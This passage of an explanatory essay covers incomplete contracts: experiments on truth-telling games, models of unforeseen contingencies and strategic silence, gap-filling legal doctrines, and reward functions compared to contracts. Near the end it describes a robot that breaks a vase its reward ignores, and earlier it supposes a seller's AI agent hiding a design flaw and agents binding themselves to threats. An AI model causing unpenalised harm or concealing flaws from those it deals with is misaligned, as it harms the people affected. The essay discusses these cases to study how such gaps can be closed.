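The repaired game forbade challenges to a "high" announcement, so an honest buyer with a good container could not be challenged. In the second half of each of four sessions, with 82 new participants in total, lying fell to 7.1 percent when there were no errors. Such games, which Moore calls simple, work only if one side's preferences are in question or both sides' preferences move together perfectly. They wouldn't help a company and a studio that each had to report something different about itself.

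### What doubt added

The misleading balls made honesty harder to sustain at every stage.

| | No errors | 5% errors | 10% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers with a high signal who announced "low" | 30.8% | 45.9% | 52.2% |
| Sellers with a high signal who challenged a "low" | 93.4% | 85.2% | 88.6% |
| Sellers with a low signal who challenged a "low" | 4.8% | 20.7% | 18.8% |
| Buyers with a low signal who announced "low", then accepted the counter-offer | 2.4% | 27.7% | 30.2% |

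Doubt explains the last two rows. Suppose a buyer sees a low signal, honestly announces "low", and the seller challenges him. If the buyer thinks that sellers challenge only after seeing a high signal, he concludes that one of the two balls was misleading, but he can't tell which. He then expects the container to be worth 45 on average, so he takes it at 25. A seller who expects this has a reason to challenge honest buyers too.

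Buyers lied about as often when the balls were wrong 1 percent of the time as when they were wrong 5 percent of the time. But the experiment doesn't reproduce the mathematical argument exactly. Sellers kept challenging most lies, so lying was still a bad choice, and buyers lied more partly because they wrongly expected to get away with it. When the experimenters barred challenges to "high", 27.0 percent of buyers with a high signal lied in the rounds with 10 percent errors, compared with the 7.1 percent who lied without errors. That gap is the clearest measure of the effect of doubt, because buyers could no longer be challenged for truthfully saying "high".

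The participants were strangers playing a game that someone else had designed. Maskin suggested to the experimenters that parties who write their own contract would discuss how to play it, which might make them less afraid of each other. The experimenters agreed that this was worth testing.

### Anger at a challenge

Aghion and colleagues also chose their amounts to keep anger from affecting the results. After the seller challenges a buyer's lie, accepting the counter-offer leaves the buyer with 20 and the seller with 50, and refusing it leaves each with −25. A buyer who wanted revenge would have to give up 45 to cost the seller 75, or 60 cents for each dollar of damage. The researchers estimated from an earlier experiment that people in this position would give up between 17 and 46 cents per dollar.

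Other designs make revenge much cheaper. In the game with values of 14 and 10, a liar who refuses the offer at 6 gives up only 1, because buying the item is worth 8 to him and a 50% chance of getting it is worth 7. The seller ends up with −2 instead of 15, if that chance is worth 7 to her as well. The liar therefore pays about 6 cents for each dollar of damage. If people would really pay up to 46 cents, many liars would refuse out of spite, and a seller who expected this wouldn't challenge them.

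Fehr, Powell and Wilkening (2021), in *Behavioral Constraints on the Design of Subgame-Perfect Implementation Mechanisms*, found that in games with large fines, buyers retaliated against sellers who had legitimately challenged them. An earlier version of the study, *Handing Out Guns at a Knife Fight* (2014), reported that this retaliation made sellers reluctant to challenge, and that most people opted out of the game when they had the choice. Redesigning the game solved some problems and created others.

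By 2021, Fehr and colleagues had a better fix. They added people's urge to retaliate to the theory, then used the revised theory to design a new game that led to high rates of truth-telling and efficient trade. They conclude that a mechanism has to suit the psychology of the people who will use it. This makes it harder to treat message games as a general substitute for foresight, because the parties would need to predict each other's urge to retaliate as well as their payoffs.

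Doubt and anger can also combine. When signals are unreliable, an honest buyer who is challenged may find accepting and refusing almost equally good, so even mild resentment can lead the buyer to refuse. The 60-cent safeguard applies only to rounds without errors.

### Would software agents do better?

None of these players were AI agents, so applying the results to AI agents is an inference. The economics index IDEAS lists works that cite the 2021 experiment, and none has a language model in its title, but computer scientists could have tested one without citing the experiment.

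Software agents would share the problem of doubt. The 2012 theorem is about perfectly rational players, so better reasoning doesn't remove the doubt. Two agents that read the same data feed, and know that they both do, would have no such doubt, but then a program could read the feed and set the price directly, without a message game. Agents need the game for facts that no feed records, such as whether a translation reads well, and their judgements of those facts are likely to differ a little.

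Fear of an irrational partner might be easier to remove. If a buyer's agent could inspect the seller's program and confirm that it never challenges an honest "high", the agent would have no reason to lie out of caution. But if the agents come from different developers who keep their code private, each still has to guess what the other will do. A developer could also train an agent on thousands of practice rounds in which it sometimes tells the truth, so that it learns how sellers respond to honest reports, which the habitual liars in Melbourne never did.

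An agent that cares only about money wouldn't refuse a good counter-offer out of spite, though a language model trained on human writing might imitate people who do. An agent can also refuse without anger if its developer has fixed that policy in advance. In the Melbourne game, a seller who knows the buyer has such a policy loses 25 if she challenges a lie and earns 10 if she lets it pass. She therefore lets it pass, and the buyer makes 60 instead of 35. The message game depends on nobody carrying out a threat that would hurt them when the time came, but an agent that can bind itself can make such a threat. If the seller's agent had also bound itself to challenge every lie, the two would each lose 25 and trade nothing.

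## What if a party cannot imagine the contingency at all?

Everyone in the Melbourne experiment knew that the container was worth either 70 or 20. The irrelevance theorem likewise assumes that the parties to a contract can list every possible payoff and give each one a probability. A party who is unaware of a contingency may omit its payoff from the list.

Failing to imagine a contingency sometimes does no harm. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Recent developments in modeling unforeseen contingencies*, give the example of choosing a route to work. Nobody thinks of every ambulance or building site that might delay them, but anyone with a good estimate of how long each route takes can still choose well. They may choose badly if that estimate is wrong.

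### A clause without a limit

Suppose the toy company agrees to pay the studio 50 for a toy worth 100. Both expect the toy to cost either 40 or 60 to make, with equal probability. The studio can't afford a loss, so the contract also requires the company to pay any cost above 40, whatever the reason. The company expects to gain 40 on average, and the studio gains 10 either way.

In November the government bans the dye in the fabric, and the only legal substitute raises the cost to 500. Neither side had thought about dyes, or about any cost above 60. Under the clause, the company owes 510 for a toy worth 100. Both would rather cancel, which saves 400, but if they split that saving equally, the company still pays the studio 210 to get out of the deal.

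The parties didn't need to describe a dye ban, because the clause covered every cause. The company's mistake was accepting an unlimited cost when the most it had pictured paying under the clause was 20. If it had considered a cost of 500, it would have asked for a cap or a right to cancel. Maskin and Tirole's number-based contract wouldn't have helped either, because it assigns a toy and a price to each payoff table that the parties thought possible, and the true table isn't one of them.

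Dekel and colleagues distinguish being unable to imagine an event from giving it a probability of zero. Suppose a friend had remarked in January that the government might or might not ban some dyes. A company that had already considered a ban and ruled it out would have learned nothing from the remark, but one that had never thought about dyes might have responded by asking for a cap.

### Why the usual model leaves out unawareness

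Economists normally describe uncertainty as a list of possible states of the world. In this description, people may not know which state they are in, but they know what they don't know. Dekel and colleagues give the example of a basketball fan who knows that he doesn't know how Vancouver did against Sacramento. But if it has never occurred to him that the league might set up a team in Toulouse, he doesn't know whether it will, and he doesn't know that he doesn't know.

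Dekel and colleagues proved that the usual model can't represent this fan. They assume that someone who is unaware of an event doesn't know it, and doesn't know that he doesn't know it. They also assume that he is unaware of being unaware of it, and never knows that he is unaware of that particular event.

Call the fan's unawareness of the Toulouse team U. He is unaware of U, so he doesn't know that he doesn't know U. But it is true in every state that he doesn't know U, and the usual model assumes that people know whatever is true in every state. He must therefore know that he doesn't know U, which is a contradiction.

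Theorists have avoided this problem by giving the party a less complete description of the world than the analyst has. Zhao (2010), in *Unawareness and Contracts*, gives the example of a worker who wonders whether a job's salary is high or low but never asks whether the working conditions are good or bad. Salary and conditions together make four possible states, but the worker conceives of only two.

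If a person's description of the world leaves more out, we have to ask what she expects to get from each choice. In another example by Dekel and colleagues, a person thinks only about the weather when she chooses whether to buy an umbrella, save her money or invest it in Haiti.

| | Wet, Haiti calm | Wet, revolt in Haiti | Dry, Haiti calm | Dry, revolt in Haiti |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Umbrella | 5 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
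| Savings | 0 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Investment | 10 | −100 | 10 | −100 |

One proposal is that she takes the absence of a revolution for granted. Investing then seems to pay 10 whether or not it rains, so she invests. If the chance of rain is 50 percent, the umbrella would be the better choice once the chance of a revolution exceeded about 4 percent. The drawback is that in many settings she behaves exactly like someone who gave a revolution a probability of zero.

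### Paying to keep options open

David Kreps argued that we can tell a person expects surprises if she pays for flexibility. Suppose the company can order a plush octopus now, order a wooden crane now, or pay extra to choose between them in November. If it were sure that the octopus would be at least as good as the crane whatever happened, it would gain nothing by waiting. If it pays to wait, it must think the crane could turn out better, even if it can't say why.

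Kreps showed that, under certain conditions, such a person behaves as if she had a list of possible future tastes h and valued a menu m of options b at

V(m) = Σₕ max U(b, h), where b is the best option on the menu for each h.

If the octopus is worth 10 and the crane 4 under one future taste, and the octopus is worth 3 and the crane 8 under another, then the total value across both tastes is 13 for the octopus alone, 12 for the crane alone and 18 for the choice between them.

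These future tastes are hard to identify. Dekel and colleagues describe someone who prefers longer menus. Three future tastes can explain her choices, as can three different ones or all six together, so we can't tell from her choices how many surprises she has in mind. Later models solved this by adding lotteries to the menus, but still couldn't separate how likely a surprise is from how much it matters.

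Dekel and colleagues saw several obstacles to using Kreps's model in contract theory. It lacks meaningful probabilities, and it covers only one person, while a contract needs at least two. It also closely resembles Grossman, Hart and Moore's models of unverifiable facts. Maskin and Tirole had argued that such facts needn't limit a contract, so Kreps's model might lead to nothing new.

They also wanted an example of behaviour that the standard theory couldn't explain, like the one Daniel Ellsberg gave for unknown probabilities in 1961, which showed theorists what a better theory had to do. Finally, they thought it inappropriate to assume that people correctly anticipate the payoffs of events they haven't foreseen, but doubted that dropping the assumption would have interesting consequences. Later work on unequally informed parties suggests they were too pessimistic.

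*Awareness of unawareness* (Karni and Vierø, 2017) supplied some of the missing probabilities. In its model, a person has beliefs about how likely she is to discover a consequence she can't yet imagine, and assigns a utility to it even though it may not exist. *An intertemporal model of growing awareness* (Vierø, 2021) extended the approach to decisions over long periods.

A company that thought this way might put a 5 percent chance on a surprise it couldn't name and insist on a right to cancel, which would have protected it when the dye was banned. But the irrelevance theorem still doesn't hold, because the parties can't work out payoffs for a number-based contract from a 5 percent chance of something they can't imagine.

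### Known payoffs, no description

*Unforeseen contingencies* (Al-Najjar, Anderlini and Felli, 2002), later published as *Undescribable Events* (2006), models the opposite problem. The parties understand the contingencies and know their consequences and probabilities, but any description they write leaves out features that matter. This is because a description can list only a finite number of features, and the best contract depends on the features in a very complex way.

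Imagine two vineyards that want to share the risk of a bad year. Both know how often the weather favours each of them and how much money is at stake. They could write a rule based on rainfall in May, but a hot June reverses its effect, and wind in July reverses it again. However long they make the rule, it still pays the wrong vineyard in a good share of years.

These vineyards know what Maskin and Tirole's parties know, so a message game might help them, although the irrelevance theorem can fail in some cases, including insurance. The company that never thought about dyes, however, doesn't know what payoffs to report or prepare for.

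### The insurer who says nothing

Often one party has thought of a contingency and the other hasn't. In *Incorporating Unawareness into Contract Theory*, Filiz-Ozbay (2011) asks whether an insurer will mention a risk that a customer has never considered. A customer who reads about a new risk has to decide how likely it is. She can't trust the insurer's figure, so she estimates the likelihood from the offer, assuming at least that the insurer doesn't expect to lose money on it.

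In one of Filiz-Ozbay's examples, a property worth 1,000 has a 99 percent chance of suffering damage of 100 and a 1 percent chance of suffering damage of 900. The owner dislikes risk (her utility is the square root of her wealth) and has thought only of the smaller damage. The insurer can keep quiet about the larger damage and sell her cover for the smaller one at a price of 100, for an average profit of 1.

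The insurer can also mention the larger damage and offer full cover for about 896, though it will pay out only 108 on average. The owner may accept if the offer leads her to think the larger damage is 99 percent likely. If she were right, the insurer would still expect a profit of about 4, so the offer is consistent with her belief. Its actual expected profit is 788, because the offer has frightened her into overestimating the risk.

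A more suspicious owner would ask why the insurer told her about the larger damage. If that damage really were 99 percent likely, the insurer could have kept quiet, collected 100 and almost never paid out. Filiz-Ozbay therefore considers a stricter test, in which the owner must also believe that the offer is the insurer's best option.

This test limits the insurer's gains but doesn't end them. If the owner gives the larger damage a probability of q, she will pay up to 1,000 − (30 − 20q)² for full cover. She then expects the insurer to earn 400q(1 − q), compared with 100q if it had kept quiet. The offer passes the test if q is at most 75 percent, so she might still pay 775, about seven times the average payout.

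Suspicion can even discourage disclosure. In another example, the property is worth 10, and there is a 1 percent chance that the damage is 8.79 and a 99 percent chance that it is 9. The owner has thought only of the 8.79 loss. If she buys cover for that alone, the insurer will almost always keep her premium and pay nothing.

Full cover would hardly reduce the owner's risk, because the two losses are so similar, and she would pay at most 0.0025 more than her expected payout for it. An insurer who mentioned the larger loss would therefore seem to be giving up money, and no such offer passes the stricter test. An offer that doesn't mention the larger loss passes, because the owner doesn't know that the insurer is leaving anything out.

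The buyer won't learn of the missing risks from a catch-all exclusion in the small print either. Filiz-Ozbay points out that a buyer who thinks the policy lists every risk will conclude that a clause excluding "anything not specified here" excludes nothing.

This behaviour is close to the kind of example Dekel and colleagues wanted. A buyer might pay exactly 100 for cover against a loss of 100, and more if the policy also covers a larger loss she had never considered. A buyer who had considered the larger loss and given it a probability of zero would pay nothing extra.

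### When competitors speak up

Filiz-Ozbay finds that competition can lead an insurer to disclose the risk. Suppose several insurers in the first example cover only the damage of 100. Competition pushes the premium down to 99, their average payout. If one insurer then mentions the damage of 900, the owner realises that the others can break even at 99 only if the larger damage has a probability of at least 1 percent. She will therefore pay about 112 for full cover. The insurer that offers it pays out 108 on average, so it makes a profit and wins every customer.

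This is certain to work if some unmentioned loss would leave the buyer at least as badly off as she would be facing the risks she knows about without insurance. If every unmentioned loss is milder than that, competing insurers may all keep quiet. There is also always an equilibrium in which they all disclose everything and charge the fair price.

Xavier Gabaix and David Laibson found that in other markets, customers can stay unaware even under intense competition, as Auster (2012) reports in *Asymmetric Awareness and Moral Hazard*. For example, a shop might sell printers cheaply and make its money on ink. A competitor that explains the ink pricing to a customer doesn't win their business, because the customer is now better off buying the cheap printer from the first shop and getting ink elsewhere, while other customers overpay for ink.

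How much people are told also depends on how much they already know. Lei and Zhao (2021), in *Delegation and Information Disclosure with Unforeseen Contingencies*, studied a financial expert who decides which possibilities to reveal to an investor. The expert reveals all of them to an investor who already knows of many, but only some or none to an investor who knows of few.

### Should the owner mention the recall?

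Auster studied an owner who knows of a risk that the manager has never thought of but could reduce. For example, the firm's product might harm consumers and lead to a recall, which is less likely if the manager works hard. If the owner keeps quiet, the contract can pay her the minimum after a recall, and she won't consider this when deciding whether to take the job. Telling her lets the owner use whether a recall happens as evidence of how hard she worked.

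An invented example shows how these effects compare. The manager's satisfaction is the square root of her pay, minus 1 if she works hard, and she could get a satisfaction of 9 from another job. Sales are good with a probability of 75 percent if she works hard and 50 percent if she doesn't. The cheapest contract based on sales alone that gets her to take the job and work hard pays 121 for good sales and 49 for bad, an average of 103. If the owner doesn't tell her about recalls, she gets nothing when one happens.

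| Chance of a recall if she works hard | Chance if she doesn't | Average pay if the owner keeps quiet | Average pay if the owner tells her |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 21% | 102.0 | 100.2 |
| 10% | 30% | 92.7 | 101.1 |

If hard work nearly rules out a recall, the owner does better by telling the manager that one could happen. A recall is then strong evidence that she was idle, so the owner can motivate her mainly by threatening low pay after a recall and keep the rest of her pay steadier. If recalls are common even when she works hard, the owner saves more by keeping quiet. Auster concludes that employers reveal contingencies that are unlikely but informative about effort. An employer who could observe effort directly would reveal nothing.

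Reading the contract with suspicion usually wouldn't help this manager. As long as the owner seems to be making a profit and hard work seems worth paying for, the contract is exactly what an honest owner would offer in the world as the manager sees it. It might look odd if surprises were more likely alongside certain results, such as very high sales, because the owner would then want to promise unusually high pay for those results, knowing that a surprise would often cancel it.

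If managers reject offers that look odd, competition leads to full disclosure only when there are enough employers. Suppose employers who all stay silent share a hidden profit of 100, while one who discloses could hire everyone at a profit of 30. Two employers would stay silent, since each makes 50 that way. With four, each would make only 25 by staying silent, so one would disclose.

### The cost of thinking ahead

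Tirole (2008), in *Cognition and Incomplete Contracts*, describes parties who know they may have missed something and can investigate. Anyone can foresee that the price of oil may rise, he notes, but the parties may still not think to link the contract price to it. Investigating takes managers' time and adds to legal fees, so some gaps aren't worth looking for.

In an invented example, a museum orders a display case to a standard design. The case costs 40 to build and is worth 100 to the museum if the design has no flaw. Two times in five the design has a flaw and the case is worth only 60, though the builder can fix the flaw after delivery for 10. Before signing the contract, the museum can pay its lawyers 3 to search for a flaw, and if there is one, they find it half the time. The parties split all gains equally, and the builder expects the museum to search.

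| | Museum's gain before the search fee | Builder's gain |
|---|---|---|
| The design suits | 35 | 25 |
| The museum finds the flaw before signing | 30 | 30 |
| The flaw appears after delivery | 10 | 40 |

Finding a flaw early gains the museum 20, but only 10 of that is a real saving. The other 10 comes from the builder, who could have charged for the repair. The search finds a flaw one time in five, so on average it is worth 4 to the museum and 2 to the pair. The museum therefore pays the 3 to search, which leaves the pair worse off by 1. Tirole calls such a contract too complete. The museum would gain by convincing the builder that it won't search, because the builder would then accept a lower price.

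A builder who notices the flaw won't mention it, because the builder earns 40 by staying silent and 30 by disclosing it. No one can sell the warning either, since describing the better design reveals that it is needed. If the later repair cost 36 instead of 10, the builder would earn only 27 by staying silent, and so would disclose the flaw. A seller therefore discloses a problem when fixing it later would waste enough money. Tirole also finds that competition between sellers need not reduce spending on searching.

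AI agents, which Tirole doesn't discuss, might change these sums. If an agent could do the lawyers' search for 0.1 instead of 3, the search would benefit the museum and the builder jointly, as well as the museum alone. But the builder's agent would have the same reason as the builder to keep quiet.

A party can also falsely claim that something unforeseen has happened. *Unforeseen Contingency and Renegotiation with Asymmetric Information* considers a seller who knows more than the buyer about everything relevant, including what each action is worth to the buyer. When this seller makes such a claim, the buyer can't entirely dismiss it. If the buyer didn't consider when signing that something unforeseen might happen, the two may write a contract that seems complete, then renegotiate it and end up with a wasteful result.

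## How do law and custom fill the gaps?

If the toy company refuses to pay the studio 510 after the dye is banned, and the two can't settle, one of them can sue. A judge then has to decide who bears the loss.

The parties' own promises don't help much with a matter they never discussed. In *Democratic Defaults*, Stone (2026) cites the legal scholar Richard Craswell, who argued in 1989 that the morality of promising gives courts no guidance on filling gaps.

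According to *The Law and Economics of Costly Contracting* (Schwartz and Watson, 2001), if the parties meant to make a contract but left out a detail, an American court may supply a standard legal term, a customary term from their industry or a clause it considers reasonable. The Uniform Commercial Code (UCC), a set of rules on sales that nearly every American state has adopted, lets courts fill in a missing price, delivery time or level of quality. Courts also consider how the parties have behaved. If a buyer has accepted substandard deliveries before, a court may limit its right to reject the next one.

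### The term most parties would choose

A default rule applies unless the parties replace it. One way to choose the rule is to adopt the term most parties in that position would have agreed on, so that they don't have to write it down.

Suppose 100 pairs of traders need a rule on who pays for goods damaged in transit. Eighty pairs want the seller to pay, twenty want the buyer to, and writing a clause costs each pair 2. If the default rule makes the seller pay, the twenty pairs write their own clauses and spend 40 in total. If it makes the buyer pay, the eighty write clauses and spend 160. These totals assume that every pair finds a clause worth writing. A pair that would gain less than 2 from one accepts the default even if it prefers the other rule.

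### Making the informed party speak

In their 1989 article *Filling Gaps in Incomplete Contracts*, Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner argued that the law should sometimes fill a gap with a term that at least one party dislikes, so that the party has to ask for something else and reveal what it knows. They called this a penalty default. For example, American courts will supply a missing price, but they generally won't enforce a sale with no stated quantity. The parties can state the quantity far more easily than a court can work it out later.

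Their best-known example is Hadley v Baxendale, an English case from 1854. A crankshaft had broken at a flour mill in Gloucester, and the owners sent it by carrier to engineers in Greenwich as a pattern for a new one. The carrier delivered it several days late, so the mill stood idle for longer. The court held that a carrier owes compensation only for losses that normally follow from a delay, or that both sides had in mind when they made the contract. A mill might well have had a spare shaft, so the carrier didn't owe the lost profits.

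To see what this rule does, suppose a carrier has ten customers it can't tell apart. Nine would each lose 10 from a delay, and the tenth would lose 110. The chance of a delay is 10 percent, and the carrier can halve it for any parcel by spending 3 on extra care. That care saves an average of 0.5 on an ordinary parcel and 5.5 on the tenth, so it is worth what it costs only for the tenth.

The average loss is 20, so a carrier that has to pay every loss in full expects to pay 2 per parcel and adds 2 to every fare. It takes no extra care, because that would save it only 1 on the average parcel. The tenth shipper pays 2 for cover worth 11. That shipper doesn't identify itself, because the carrier would then charge it 8.5 (3 for the care and 5.5 for the remaining risk).

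Now suppose the carrier owes at most 10 unless a shipper has told it about a larger loss. The carrier adds 1 to the ordinary fare. If the tenth shipper stays silent, it pays 1 and expects to lose another 10 without compensation. It does better to tell the carrier about its larger loss and pay 8.5.

| | Carrier owes every loss | Carrier owes 10 unless warned |
|---|---|---|
| Each ordinary shipper pays | 2 | 1 |
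| The tenth shipper pays | 2 | 8.5 |
| Extra care | For nobody | For the tenth parcel |
| Total cost of delays and care | 20 | 17.5 |

Ordinary shippers might speak up too. When the carrier owes every loss, each of them overpays by 1 and would give up any claim above 10 for a lower fare. If talking to the carrier costs less than 1, all nine do it, and the carrier can work out who the tenth is. Both rules then lead to the same care, but full liability takes nine conversations instead of the one needed when liability is limited. If a conversation costs between 1 and 2.5, only the limit on liability leads the tenth shipper to speak up.

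This assumes that carriers compete. If a carrier has no rivals and learns how much a parcel matters, it may raise its fare by more than the extra care costs. The shipper may therefore prefer to say nothing, a problem Jason Johnston raised in 1990.

A penalty default also works only if one of the parties has the information. The insurer in Filiz-Ozbay's example knew about the damage of 900 that the property owner had never considered. If the law made insurers cover every loss they hadn't excluded by name, this insurer would lose 8 on average by charging 100 and keeping quiet, so it would have to mention the larger damage. The owners of the dental practice may have been planning their merger when their AI agent promised a patient the first Thursday of every month. A court that resolved the doubt in the patient's favour would give such owners a reason to tell their agent about the plan. But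 no rule could have prompted a warning about the baker's street if neither she nor her landlord had thought of it.

### A burnt hall and a missing procession

When an event makes a contract impossible to perform, a court may excuse the parties under the doctrine of impossibility. In Taylor v Caldwell (1863), a promoter had hired a music hall in London for four concerts, and it burned down before the first. The contract had no term about fire. The promoter sued for the money he had spent on preparations and lost, because the court held that both sides had assumed the hall would still exist.

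In Krell v Henry (1903), a man had rented rooms for two days to watch the coronation procession of Edward VII. The king fell ill and the procession didn't take place. The rooms were still available, but the court released the man from paying the rest of the rent because he no longer had a reason to use them. This is frustration of purpose, in which an event destroys the reason for the contract.

A third doctrine, impracticability, covers a promise that someone could still keep, but only at an extreme cost. The UCC excuses a seller when an event makes delivery impracticable and the contract was based on the assumption that the event wouldn't happen. According to an official comment, higher costs alone aren't enough, because a fixed price exists to cover ordinary movements in the market. But a severe shortage caused by a war, an embargo or a local crop failure may be enough.

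In Alcoa v Essex (1980), a judge kept a contract in force but wrote a new price formula for it. Alcoa had agreed in 1967 to turn Essex's alumina into aluminium for many years, at a price that partly followed a national index of industrial prices. Electricity is a major cost of making aluminium, and after the 1973 oil shock its price rose much faster than the index. Alcoa stood to lose more than $60 million under the original formula. The parties settled before an appeal court could rule on the new one. Most courts only decide whether a contract stands, and the prevailing view among scholars is that they should do no more than that, according to *Courts of Law and Unforeseen Contingencies*, by Anderlini, Felli and Postlewaite.

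Judges don't agree on how unforeseen an event has to be to excuse a broken promise. In a 1974 Massachusetts case, the court asked whether the parties could reasonably have foreseen the event as a real possibility. If they could have, but left it out of the contract, they had implicitly left the risk with whoever made the promise. A car dealer lost on the same reasoning in Lloyd v Murphy (1944). He had leased land just before the United States entered the Second World War and then faced severe limits on selling new cars, but the court held that both sides had known war might come.

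But when a fire led the American government to cancel a logging contract, the court asked only whether the parties had considered such damage to the forest, not whether they should have. That test is more lenient toward people who were unaware of a risk, but it also gives them less reason to look for one. Neither test clearly settles the case of the dyes. The company had never thought of a ban, but it had promised to cover the studio's extra costs "whatever the reason", and a judge could decide that this promise included costs caused by a ban.

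### The court as insurer

Anderlini and colleagues used a model to work out when a court should void a contract. Although their article is titled "Courts of Law and Unforeseen Contingencies", the parties in the model know that something may go wrong but can't describe it. Only the seller is averse to risk. A court that voids the contract after a disaster protects the seller from a ruinous loss, but it also exposes the buyer to hold-up, because the two have to bargain again after the buyer has invested.

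Suppose a hotel orders a boat that normally costs a yard 100 to build. The hotel can spend 34 on a jetty that makes the boat worth 40 more to it. A timber shortage would add 20 to the yard's cost and a war would add 300, and each has a 10 percent chance of happening. Either event would also make boats more valuable, so this one would still be worth building. If a court voids the contract, the yard can demand the boat's full value when they renegotiate, as the seller can in the model, and the hotel gets nothing back from its jetty.

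| The court voids the contract | Hotel's average return on the jetty | Hotel builds the jetty | Largest extra cost the yard must bear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 40 | Yes | 300 |
| After a war | 36 | Yes | 20 |
| After a shortage | 36 | Yes | 300 |
| After either | 32 | No | 0 |

The hotel cares only about how often the court voids contracts, while the yard cares much more about which ones. So if the court is going to intervene in one case out of ten, it should choose the cases with the biggest shocks. In the general model, a buyer who invests an amount e at a cost of w(e) stops where

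w′(e) = hR

Here h is the probability that the court upholds the contract and R is what each unit of investment adds to the buyer's value. Anderlini and colleagues prove that the court's best policy is to void the contract if the shock exceeds a certain threshold and enforce it otherwise. The court should not enforce every contract, because the possible losses in the model have no upper limit, and it should never void one over a trivial risk.

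The court in this model has only a rough idea of how large the shock was. If it could observe the seller's costs exactly, the parties could tie the price to those costs and wouldn't need the court's help. The court also has to treat like cases alike, so it must decide which cases are alike. In 1956 the Suez Canal closed while a ship owned by the company Transatlantic was carrying American wheat to Iran, and the ship had to go around Africa. Transatlantic sued for its extra costs and lost. If the court had excused Transatlantic, the ruling might have applied only to later closures of Suez, to the closure of any canal, or to any event that made transport more expensive. The broader the category, the more often future contracts fall through and the less people invest in them.

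Excusing someone after a disaster only moves money from one party to the other. The gain comes from later parties, who can invest knowing that they have some protection. The model therefore fits some famous cases badly. In Krell v Henry, it's hard to find an investment that either side would have held back without that protection, and Anderlini and colleagues suspect the judges were simply being fair. The model better fits a 1986 case in which a Minnesota court let a customer cancel an order for four truck chassis, which the dealer had already ordered, after the firm due to supply the bus bodies went out of business. If courts did this routinely, dealers would prepare less for such orders.

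Parties can agree in advance on what will excuse them from performing, and many contracts include a force majeure clause, which covers wars, natural disasters and anything else beyond the parties' control. Half an inch of snow is also beyond a haulier's control, but no judge would excuse a late delivery because of it, so someone still has to decide how severe an event must be. Anderlini and colleagues concede that in their simple model the parties could arrange the same protection privately, and that the result fails if the buyer holds all the bargaining power after the court steps in.

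### Should judges leave firms alone?

Schwartz and Scott (2003), in *Contract Theory and the Limits of Contract Law*, argue that courts should do much less, at least when both parties are businesses. They exclude consumers, employees and very small firms, but include any company with at least five employees. In their view, businesses want the contract that creates the largest joint gain, because each expects its share to depend on bargaining power it already has. Businesses also know their own affairs better than a judge does. Schwartz and Scott conclude that courts should enforce what the parties wrote, read the words in their ordinary sense, and otherwise not intervene.

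Schwartz and Scott think useful default rules are rare. A good one has to be simple, suit very different businesses, apply in only a few circumstances and rely on facts that a court can easily establish. Firms write around a rule that fails these tests, so it only adds to their costs. In a later article (2020), they add that the drafters of America's default rules lacked the local knowledge that good ones require, so they fell back on broad standards, such as reasonableness, that courts can apply anywhere.

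Courts that look beyond the text also make detailed contracts more expensive. In an example by Schwartz and Watson, a seller can spend 20 to improve a product. Without the investment, the product is worth 20 to the buyer three-quarters of the time and −20 otherwise. With it, the product is worth 80 half the time, 20 a quarter of the time and −20 a quarter of the time. The two don't trade when the product is worth −20, so their expected gain, after the cost of the investment, is 25 with it and 15 without it.

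Under a contract with one fixed price, the seller never invests. The seller does invest if the contract lets the buyer choose between paying one price to take the product and another to refuse it. This works only if renegotiating is somewhat costly, which reduces the joint gain from 25 to 24. A contract that depends on reports from both sides achieves the full 25 but costs twice as much to create. Part of that cost is the expected cost of a lawsuit, which rises as courts admit more evidence.

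| Cost of the two-price contract | 0.5 | 5 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint gain, fixed price | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Joint gain, two prices | 23.5 | 19 | 12 |
| Joint gain, reports from both | 24 | 15 | 1 |

As contracts become more expensive, the two parties move to simpler ones and eventually give up the investment. Courts also refuse to enforce clauses that forbid renegotiation, because they hold that the parties' latest wishes count most. This is one practical reason parties don't make their contracts irrevocable, a question Maskin and Tirole raise. Schwartz and Watson would let firms decide for themselves whether to forbid renegotiation, as would Schwartz and Scott.

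The strength of this objection to an insuring court depends on whether firms are averse to risk. Schwartz and Scott assume that they generally aren't, since a firm has many contracts and its shareholders own many firms. If so, the boatyard needs no protection, and voiding its contract only discourages building jetties. But they acknowledge that in a volatile market one contract can threaten a firm's survival. They take this as a reason to enforce contracts, because a buyer may fail if its supplier doesn't perform. A supplier can face the same danger if the court holds it to its price, as a yard with an extra cost of 300 would.

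Their claim that firms choose better terms than judges is also strongest for matters the firms thought about. If neither firm considered an event, they made no choice about it for the court to respect, and enforcing the literal words assigns the loss by accident.

In *Economic analysis of contract law*, an article first published in 2003, Posner (2020) points out a problem with blaming gaps on limited foresight. Economists then have to assume that people are rational enough to consider legal rules when they invest or break a contract, but not when they design one. The hotel seems to fit this description, since it works out how often courts void contracts but can't write a clause about wars. However, it can count past rulings without being able to describe the next disaster. The objection is harder to answer for a party who thinks her contract covers everything, because she has no reason to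 count rulings.

### Walking around the vase

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, who compared reward functions to contracts, think AI designers have most to learn from this legal and social background. In an example they borrow from earlier work on AI safety, a robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room and earns a reward for each one. Later somebody puts a vase in its path, and the robot knocks it over because its reward doesn't depend on vases.

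A worker on the same terms would walk around the vase. Her contract doesn't mention vases either, but courts and custom add implied terms to what the parties wrote. If she broke the vase, she might have to pay for it, lose her job, damage her reputation, or just feel ashamed. Her employer knows this too, so he can hire her without listing every object she must avoid.

Designers can't fix the robot by adding a penalty for broken vases, or for disturbing things in general, because whether people mind depends on the situation. Nobody minds about the vase if the boxes contain medical supplies for badly injured patients, but the patients may mind very much if they believe the vase is sacred. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore want the robot to learn to predict which actions the people around it would condemn, and to count that condemnation as a loss. They compare this to the way people internalise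 rules as children and feel guilt even when nobody is watching. They consider the alternative, loading a particular community's values into the machine, as impossible as writing a complete contract.

Learning what a community will condemn differs from learning what one person wants. The employer, in a hurry, may not care about the vase, but everyone else in the building would still blame the worker for breaking it. What a community will condemn depends on how its members respond to each other, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that it can't be reduced to a list of individual preferences.

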